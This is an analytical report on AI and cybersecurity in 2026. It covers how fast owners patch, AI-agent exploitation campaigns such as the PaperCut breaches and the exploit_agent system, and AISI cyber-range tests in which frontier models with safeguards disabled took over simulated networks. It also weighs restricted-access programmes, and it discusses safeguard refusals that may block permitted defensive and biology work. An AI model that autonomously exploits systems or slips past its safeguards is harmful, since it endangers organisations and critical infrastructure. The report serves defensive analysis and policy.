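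5. Installation: each owner works out which machines need the update, tests it and installs it.
6. Verification: the owner checks that the update reached every machine and that nobody broke in first.

An attacker who finds a software flaw keeps quiet about it, and the software's maker may learn of it only from the victims. Until the maker issues a fix, the flaw is called a zero-day, and even the most careful owner is at risk. Afterwards it is called an n-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can still exploit on a system until its owner installs the fix.

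Releasing a patch helps attackers because they can compare the corrected code with the old version and work out what was wrong. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that Google's threat researchers think language models are especially good at this. The attacker can give the model a small set of material, such as the two versions and the release notes, while a search for a zero-day has to cover far more. The software's maker can leave details out of the notice, but it can't hide the change from people who need to install it.

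AI has sped up the steps that consist mainly of reading and writing code. Partners in the restricted-access programmes have used it to find many flaws, attackers use it to write exploits, and software makers can use it to draft patches. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also expect it to help defenders harden their systems and detect threats, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

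Installing patches depends more on people and schedules. A hospital might install updates only in a maintenance window, a planned period when it can manage without the system. It also has good reason to test an update first, since a faulty one could shut the system down. An AI agent might do the testing faster, but the hospital would still have to decide when its doctors can work without patient records.

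### What attackers did in 2026

The best-documented case of this race involved PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printers. In late August its maker confirmed that attackers were exploiting two flaws and released emergency fixes. GreyNoise, a security company, then investigated one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who had used AI agents to do most of the work.

Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports GreyNoise's findings. The attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in under four hours, and had administrator control of a victim's network two hours later. The agents eventually compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, at one point breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

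Most of these break-ins did not get past the first stages. The agents collected credentials from 280 victims but gained administrator control of the network at only 12 organisations, or 3%. A web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website, stopped at least one attempt, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*.

The four-hour figure measures how long the attacker worked before the first break-in, not the time since PaperCut's warning. The attacker started four days after the warning, so an owner who acted within those four days would presumably have been safe from this campaign. But the next attacker could start sooner. OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that researchers using AI had working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day.

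Despite their speed, the agents still relied on the attacker to set goals and decide what to do with each break-in. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA* notes that nothing happened for days at several compromised organisations because he hadn't given further instructions. The agents also ignored some of his instructions. He had listed 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia.

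The agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so limits on who may use Astra or Mythos wouldn't have stopped this campaign.

In September, Google's investigators had seen AI agents handle several connected parts of an attack, but no fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November they described a more automated system, exploit_agent, which they had found on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system compares popular web applications before and after a fix, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it, without a person approving each step.

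The server also held data stolen from victims, so its operator had done more than experiment. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't say how many organisations the operator had attacked or establish that the data was stolen using an exploit the system wrote. The evidence from one server is not enough to support Google's announcement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

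exploit_agent used several models, including some from leading developers. Attackers can reach such models through stolen accounts as well as their own. In several cases this year, attackers broke into companies' cloud systems and used the AI services that the victims were paying for, sometimes running up more than $100,000 of charges in a day. Criminals then resell this access. Identity checks are much less useful here, because the developer has vetted the account's owner and someone else is using the account. OpenAI's demand for hardware security keys in Daybreak should make some of these thefts harder.

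Attackers have also exploited more zero-days. Google counted an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026 until August, when it counted 22. One month doesn't establish a trend, and the count doesn't show whether attackers found those flaws with AI.

AI has created extra work for defenders even when the exploits it writes fail. After the makers of PHP released fixes for two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online, many of them probably written by language models. Security staff had to check them while looking for real attacks.

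On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about open-source tools that let AI agents carry out attacks. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, by the security consultant Patrick Miller, summarises the alert and an NCSC post published six days earlier. CISA found that the tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics or the flaws that attackers exploit. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but judged that the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. Many of the tools run on cheap open models or resold access to closed ones.

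Most of the 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported 30% to 100% more breaches in October 2026 than in October 2025 or the rest of 2026. The range is only a rough guide because the firms used different baselines and some sell help to victims.

In the break-even formula, this kind of automation mostly raises A, the number of serious attempts. If the NCSC is right, A will keep rising even if the most capable models stay restricted. That would make better patching more valuable, but the case for restrictions would have to depend on what the restricted models could add.

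### How long owners take to install a fix

The largest set of figures on patching comes from the yearly data breach report by Verizon, the American telecoms company. For the 2026 edition, Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Organisations have the strongest reason to fix these flaws, since attackers have already used them.

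| Measure | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median number of such flaws per organisation | 11 | 16 |

The first two rows come from CyberScoop and the third from IT Brew's *By the numbers*. According to Blizine (2026), organisations had partly fixed another 58% of the flaws, for example on some of their machines, and had done nothing about 16%. Some organisations presumably acted after the study ended, so the 16% doesn't measure how many flaws are never fixed.

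Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of vulnerable software before attackers could use them, about 30% more than a year earlier. Over the same period, the total number of instances grew 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, so the share fixed in time fell from about 17% to 12%.

The median of 43 days makes owners look faster than they are. If they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, they can't have fixed half of them within 43 days. The median presumably covers only the flaws they eventually fixed.

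These figures don't cover 2026. CPO Magazine points out that the study ran from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos, Astra or the PaperCut campaign. When Verizon announced the report, it claimed that AI was shrinking the time available to defenders from months to hours. The repair data can't confirm that or show whether AI has since helped owners patch faster. The PaperCut case is better evidence about attackers, and it gave defenders a few days.

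*Eurasia Review* suggests a more useful measure, the time from a warning that an owner could act on to a verified defence. An owner who blocks access to a vulnerable server on the first day and patches it a month later would look worse by Verizon's median than one who does nothing for a week and then patches it, but may be safer.

### What the strongest models can do inside a network

The PaperCut agents exploited known flaws in one program. AISI has used simulated companies, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether stronger models can take over a whole network.

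In the first, The Last Ones, a model that already has access to the network must complete 32 steps to gain full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A newer version that AISI tested in May finished in 6 of 10.

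AISI built Zero Energy, announced on 1 December, to be much harder. AISI worked on the network for five months with the security company SpecterOps. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and has separate systems for office work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

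| Simulated network | Result published in 2026 | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT‑5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT‑5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT‑6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT‑6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

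The two Astra models had to obtain an administrator credential for the research systems without any hints. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, GPT‑6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT‑6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT‑6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI stopped counting one GPT‑6 Astra run because of an infrastructure failure.

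With only ten attempts each, chance could explain much of the difference between 3 and 6 successes on The Last Ones. The change on Zero Energy is too large for chance to explain. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT‑6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network, but they don't establish a success rate for any other network.

The conditions in The Last Ones were easy. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack networks like this once it had access. The model's results were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would probably have helped.

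Several conditions also made Zero Energy easier than an attack on a well-run company:

- AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards.
- An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though without login details.
- No security team was watching the network, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack.
- One set of Windows protections, including a guard for stored credentials, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
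- The software lacked fixes released since September 2026.
- The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

Other conditions made the result an underestimate. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve their performance. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Zero Energy also lacked the old equipment and forgotten accounts that real networks tend to contain. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated company may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

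The router error matters most. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as acknowledging that it put the models in "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do after someone has got inside a network, but provides little evidence about whether the models could get in.

Breaking into a network is often easier than taking it over. The PaperCut attacker gained a foothold at 395 organisations but took over the network at only 12. With a model like Astra and no safeguards, a similar attacker might take over many more. That is the most plausible harm from opening the restricted cyber functions to everyone. Its size can't be estimated from the PaperCut figures, since some victims may have escaped only because the attacker never returned to them.

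The absence of a security team is almost as important. Haigh warned that the results don't show that a model could avoid detection by capable staff. But staff would have to notice the attack in time. A median GPT‑6.2 Astra run started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 10 a.m. on Saturday, and many small organisations have nobody reading alerts during those hours. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

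In September, OpenAI rated GPT‑6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI considers its test findings consistent with that rating for both Astra models. One route to the rating requires a model to devise its own methods, given only an objective, against a well-protected target. The models did devise their own methods, but it is less clear that Zero Energy was well protected, since nobody was defending it.

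AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

AISI's earlier forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

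These estimates are uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the tasks cover only some of the skills in a real attack. But the errors are a problem for anyone who plans a temporary restriction, because Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people foresee a capability, and in 2026 the British government's own testers repeatedly foresaw it too late.

### Equipment that owners can't patch quickly

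Besides ordinary office computers, a water company has operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Owners patch OT slowly because an update may require them to stop the equipment, and a faulty update could cause a physical accident. Some of these computers are so old that their makers no longer issue fixes. Miller, who advises industrial companies, writes that OT owners have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move.

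AISI has one simulated industrial network, Cooling Tower. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems before it reached the industrial equipment. In May, the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. As with The Last Ones, nobody was defending the network and the model started with access to it, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do against a defended plant.

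Attackers can apparently already do physical damage without a model of that kind. In October they compromised refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, and in early November they reached more than 100 sites in at least ten other European countries. They set some controllers to extreme temperatures, which ruined food. *Eurasia Review* notes that investigators haven't confirmed how the attackers got in and that no public evidence links AI to the attacks.

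France's incident-response agency, CERT‑FR, advised owners to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet and restore access only through protected networks. An owner can often do this within a day, while a fix for the controller may take months to test and install.

Taking a controller off the internet also protects against more flaws than a patch, which removes only one, because a remote attacker can no longer directly reach any of the controller's flaws, including undiscovered ones. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone could reach online. Not all of them are vulnerable, but an attacker can try to break into any of them.

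CISA's binding directive BOD 26‑04 follows similar reasoning. It gives federal agencies four questions for deciding which flaws to fix first. Miller points out that owners control the answer to only one of them, whether the system is exposed to the internet. He recommends putting all control systems behind a single managed gateway and concentrating on defending that gateway.

The NCSC accepts that some systems have to stay online, and it calls on their owners to patch them within hours. Until owners replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems they can't patch, it advises them to assume an attacker may already be inside. The US standards agency, NIST, published draft revised security guidance for operational technology in September and took comments until 30 November, but the guidance isn't binding.

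Isolation can fail too. Contractors often need to adjust equipment remotely, and somebody may reopen a connection and forget to close it. An attacker who gets into the office network may find a path from there to the pumps. The gateway can also have flaws, and *Security Point Break* notes that ransomware gangs have often got in through flaws in VPNs, which many companies use for protected remote access. The company would still have to patch the gateway within hours, but only that one device rather than hundreds of controllers.

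Zero Energy had barriers of this kind, but the router error opened a way through them. AISI's review missed the error, even though its staff had designed the network as a security test. A small water company would be at least as likely to make such an error, so it needs to set up its isolation and then test it from the outside.

*Eurasia Review* recommends that operators decide in advance who may cut off remote access in an emergency and which services must keep running. After an attack, they should check passwords, settings and the physical process before trusting the equipment again, because restarting a controller doesn't prove that the attacker has gone.

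### What a four-month delay would achieve

The time-buying formula requires an estimate of how long owners take to fix half of their exposed systems. Verizon's figures don't separate browsers from water utilities, so the estimates for both have to come from assumptions and the averages for all organisations.

Browsers mostly download their own updates, and the user only has to restart the program. If half of the remaining users restarted every week, Verizon's median of 43 days would far overstate how long browsers take to patch. It almost certainly understates the time for a water utility's control systems, because it seems to leave out the flaws that owners didn't fix.

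Organisations fully fixed 26% of flaws, which gives a more cautious estimate of how fast they patch. If they had a full year to fix each flaw, they would fix half of the remaining flaws every 28 months. But many flaws must have appeared partway through the year. If organisations had six months on average, the figure would be 14 months.

| Basis | Half fixed every | Fixed after 4 days | Fixed after 4 months |
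|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (assumed) | 7 days | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| Verizon's median | 43 days | 6% | 86% |
| Verizon's 26%, with six months to act | 14 months | Under 1% | 18% |
| Verizon's 26%, with a year to act | 28 months | Under 1% | 9% |

A four-month delay would be longer than necessary for a browser, because users would have installed 90% of the fixes after a little over three weeks. A water utility would probably fix between 9% and 18% of its exposed control systems in four months, if it is no slower than the average organisation. This estimate assumes that fixes accumulate gradually, which may not be true of a utility that installs updates only during a yearly shutdown. About a third of such utilities would have their shutdown during a four-month delay, so at most a third could finish the work.

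These percentages apply to flaws that already have fixes when the delay begins. With each later fix, owners must again install it before attackers exploit the flaw, and the PaperCut attacker began work four days after the warning. At Verizon's median speed, 94% of systems would still have been exposed by then. Holding back a model for four months doesn't reduce that share unless owners use the time to become permanently faster at patching. To have 94% of systems fixed within four days, they would need to fix half of the remaining unpatched systems every day.

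Attackers with weaker models wouldn't wait during those four months either. The delay would postpone only what the restricted model adds, such as the ability to take over a network like Zero Energy after a first break-in.

Utilities could achieve much more in the same four months by taking control systems off the internet. Suppose owners disconnected half of the remaining exposed systems every month. This rate is an assumption, since no one has measured it. After four months, the 134,000 systems that Censys counted would fall by 94%, to about 8,400. If owners instead relied on patching and fixed half of the remaining systems every 28 months, about 121,000 would still be exposed and unpatched, assuming all of them needed a fix at the start.

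## Whether restricted access gives defenders a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI defend staged release by claiming that it lets selected defenders fix flaws before attackers get a model able to find them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says Project Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" to do this. The claim holds only if partners find flaws, software makers fix them and owners install the fixes, all before attackers get a comparable model. In 2026, partners found flaws much faster than software makers fixed them.

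### What Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing began on 7 April with Anthropic and eleven other launch partners, including Cisco, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

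Six weeks later, the partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic, which gave no total for how many they had fixed. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. The clearest result came from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

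The figures for open-source software are much fuller. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. Normally, an outside security firm checks each possible flaw before the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, receive a report. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead. Anthropic (2026) lists these totals for 2 November on a public dashboard:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
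|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, including 3,225 without outside review |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Reviewing is also slow, and the outside firms had checked only a sixth of the possible flaws. Up to 4,100 of the flaws they confirmed had not yet gone to maintainers, who can't use a head start to fix flaws they don't know about. The real backlog is smaller, because the confirmed total includes duplicates and problems that maintainers already knew about.

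Most of the reported flaws were still open when comparable models reached the public:

| Date of count | Reported | Patched | Still open | Next public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 | Fable 5, 18 days later |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 | GPT‑6.2 Astra, 15 days later |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post. Both public models have safeguards against the most dangerous security requests, so an attacker couldn't simply ask them to exploit the remaining vulnerabilities. The head start lasts as long as those safeguards work and attackers have no equally good model without them.

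Many of the flaws in the November row had been reported recently, and software makers conventionally get 90 days before a finder publishes the details. But maintainers had more than five months to patch the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share could be higher, since Anthropic has removed many reports as duplicates and may miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes unpatched flaws.

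### Disputes over the Glasswing figures

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. It has also traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic's work, which suggests that 217 is too low.

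Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. This conflicts with VulnCheck's reading of the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Other people do sometimes find flaws first. In one case VulnCheck describes, the security firm Aisle provided a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw.

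Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, by VulnCheck's count. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first would be a benefit of the head start.

Maintainers also disagree about the quality of the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine awaited a verdict. But Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as people's, and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source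 maintainers* (2026).

### What OpenAI's vetted users gained

OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a running count of what Daybreak's members have found and fixed, but its published test scores give some idea of what its vetted users had that others lacked.

In May it offered a preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a security version of its general model GPT‑5.5. The full version followed on 22 June, for verified defenders only, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners could use it at first. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compares the two versions:

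| Test | GPT‑5.5 | GPT‑5.5‑Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro (security tasks) | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym (developing exploits) | 26.0% | 39.5% |

The restricted version was only slightly better than the public one at reproducing flaws, but it completed about 50% more exploits. A defender without access would therefore lose little when looking for flaws, provided that the public service's filters didn't block the work, while an attacker would lose more. A restriction on exploit writing should have this effect, but defenders need exploits too. Arapov said that an engineer can verify a flaw right away when the report comes with a working exploit.

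OpenAI's code-scanning product, Codex Security, has reached many more organisations than its most restricted models. OpenAI says the product scanned more than 30,000 codebases after launching as a research preview in March, and that human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. This total isn't comparable with the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard, which is less than a hundredth as large, because OpenAI's figure doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked its figure.

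Even a wealthy software maker can take a while to fix flaws found with these models. OpenAI's researchers found two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and reported them to Google. OpenAI lists one as fixed and the other as still under coordinated disclosure.

In June OpenAI announced a programme that lets security companies build its models into their own products. It expanded the programme in August to close what *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) calls a "growing defense gap". OpenAI has also started Patch the Planet, an open-source project with the security firm Trail of Bits, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*.

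### Defenders who got access late

The organisations that patch most slowly were among the last to get access. On 2 June, Anthropic acknowledged that the first Glasswing group had too few members from power, water and healthcare. It added about 150 organisations that day, many from those sectors, but each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Fable 5 came out a week later, so a water company in the second group had at most a week's head start before the public release, compared with two months for Microsoft or Apple.

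CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, waited about as long. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* on 17 June that the agency had received full access about a week earlier but still lacked clear guidance from the White House. CISA advises thousands of organisations that will never join a restricted-access programme, so a delay at the agency affects them too.

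Outsiders could still benefit if partners warned them about what they had found. On 18 May Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Amodei that no contract should stop a partner from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its disclosure policy amid this pressure.

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most 0.1% of that number. That share understates the scheme's reach, because a fix in Firefox or Windows also protects users outside the scheme. But an organisation outside it gets no such benefit for software it wrote for itself, because nobody else will look for flaws there.

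Jaya Baloo of Aisle, who opposes the restrictions, told Help Net Security that policymakers wrongly assume attackers and defenders start from similar positions. She said defenders are short of time, people and tools, while attackers seldom have to worry about budgets or procurement rules. She would judge a tool by whether it helps defenders more than attackers overall. But nobody has measured how many break-ins organisations suffered because they lacked access to a restricted model.

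### The June export-control directive

Vetted defenders could also lose access. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the government cited technologies essential to national security and a disputed jailbreak that adversaries might exploit.

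Anthropic responded by suspending the models for everyone, and the US government later lifted the controls. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, and those organisations now knew that the US government could cut off their access overnight. A German hospital group, for example, would take a risk by planning a year of software repairs around such a model.

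European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in Évian soon afterwards, but RUSI says the meeting didn't address the directive and produced nothing conclusive. RUSI expects allies to put more effort into their own AI models, and poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If that happens, the directive, which was meant to keep capabilities from adversaries, would also reduce the number of defenders using models that American companies can monitor.

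RUSI also worries that arguments about access to the best models distract from basic security measures, such as login controls and phishing protection, which defenders can improve without anyone's permission.

### Attempts to reach more defenders

On 21 August Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5 to people who couldn't use the model directly. Business customers can have it scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. More defenders can therefore benefit from the model without having access to its most dangerous function. A list of unpatched flaws would also help an attacker, so the arrangement is safest when customers scan code that only they possess.

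Anthropic also set aside $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help to secure open-source software. In October it replaced its single level of vetted access with three, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
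| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users | None |

Glasswing's members moved to the top tier, where Anthropic reviews each new application with the US government. The bottom tier is a bigger change for defenders who had been excluded. In April, an independent researcher or a small hospital had no general way to apply for a Mythos model. Now either can pay for an ordinary subscription, prove their identity and expect an answer within two days. The safeguards may still block permitted work for users in every tier.

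Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October to give selected open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. In an early test, professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and one wrong. That is far better than Stenberg's experience with curl, perhaps because unusually close scrutiny of curl's code has already left fewer real flaws to find.

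The scanner sends its reports without human review, which removes one bottleneck but adds to the maintainers' work. Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The projects with the largest backlogs therefore have the least use for it. They need people or money to fix the flaws they already know about.

Another October scheme, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, comes closer to meeting that need. Power and water operators depend on a few suppliers to install fixes, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source*. Anthropic will give those suppliers its most advanced models and send engineers to work with them on site. The first eleven include Rockwell Automation and Hitachi, which make industrial equipment, and Dragos, which specialises in protecting it. The program should help with installing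 fixes, which earlier access to Mythos did little to speed up.

### The cost of refusals in biology

Biology has the same division between vetted users and everyone else. Approved life scientists can use GPT‑Rosalind‑6. On a test of risky biology questions, it refused about a third as many as its public counterpart, GPT‑6 Astra. Most biologists seldom ask such questions, and the public and restricted models scored almost the same on Anthropic's broader test of scientific work.

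A benchmark score doesn't measure how much a refusal hinders a research project. A scientist may lose a minute rephrasing the question, or may abandon a line of work on a vaccine. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in working laboratories. OpenAI could do so by randomly assigning approved scientists one of the two models for several months and comparing how far their projects got.

It is also harder to tell whether vetted biologists are using a head start well, because a virologist may need years to produce a treatment, while a security team can count the flaws it has fixed. Biology has no equivalent of Anthropic's dashboard, so the case for a head start there depends more on plans than on results.

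### Whether the benefit comes from restriction or from better tools

Restricting access to a model helps defenders fix flaws in time only if attackers would otherwise have used the model to exploit those flaws first. Defenders could also fix flaws with a widely released model, so the number of fixes alone is not enough to justify the restriction.

| Work | Model | Who could use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
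| Firefox, early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | The public | 22 flaws found in two weeks |
| Firefox, spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 271 flaws found and fixed |
| Companies' own code, to 22 May | Opus 4.7 | The public | Over 2,100 flaws fixed in three weeks |
| Open-source projects, to 22 May | Mostly Mythos Preview | Selected partners | 97 flaws fixed |

The first row comes from *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mythos Preview was part of an effort that found twelve times as many Firefox flaws as Opus 4.6 had. But Mozilla may have searched longer or looked at different code the second time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic has released too little detail for anyone to check. Mozilla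 could help settle this by running Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same version of Firefox with the same budget.

The last two rows suggest that who owns the code matters more than which model is used. Companies using a weaker, public model fixed over 20 times as many flaws as open-source maintainers did with reports mostly from Mythos. The main reason, as Anthropic notes, is that companies can fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers. The flaws may also differ in severity.

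For open-source software, wide release in April might have made the backlog worse. More people would have sent reports to the same volunteers, some of whom had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Baloo notes that curl's maintainer announced a month off from reviewing reports. Companies with their own code and staff would have benefited more from wide release, and they also lose the most from being left out. Saxe's argument for opening security functions in monitored, closed models is strongest for these companies.

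Firefox is the best evidence for the restriction itself. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws before a model of this class was public, and browser users install updates quickly. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, attackers could have started searching Firefox on the same day as Mozilla. They would have needed only one or two usable flaws, though nobody knows how many of the 271 they would have found.

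A short restriction can therefore help a software maker that has enough engineers and whose users update automatically. It is much less help to a volunteer project with hundreds of unread reports, or to a water company that joined in June and can install fixes only once a year.

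## How long restrictions hold before open models catch up

A restriction on one model protects people only until attackers can download another that is just as capable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, defenders had until early August before anyone could run a comparable model without safeguards. If the lag is eight months, they had until early December. The main 2026 estimates of the lag span that range.

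### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score for general ability. For each day in the 2026 period, its researchers took the best open-weight model and measured how long it had been since no closed model was clearly better.

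This method favours open models, because it counts a model as having caught up if there is even a small chance that it is really ahead. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The true lag may be longer, because the comparison leaves out closed models with too few public results, including some that companies haven't released. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and estimates that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

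For computer security, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and also tested it on simulated networks. GLM‑5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. On the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly better than their scores suggest.

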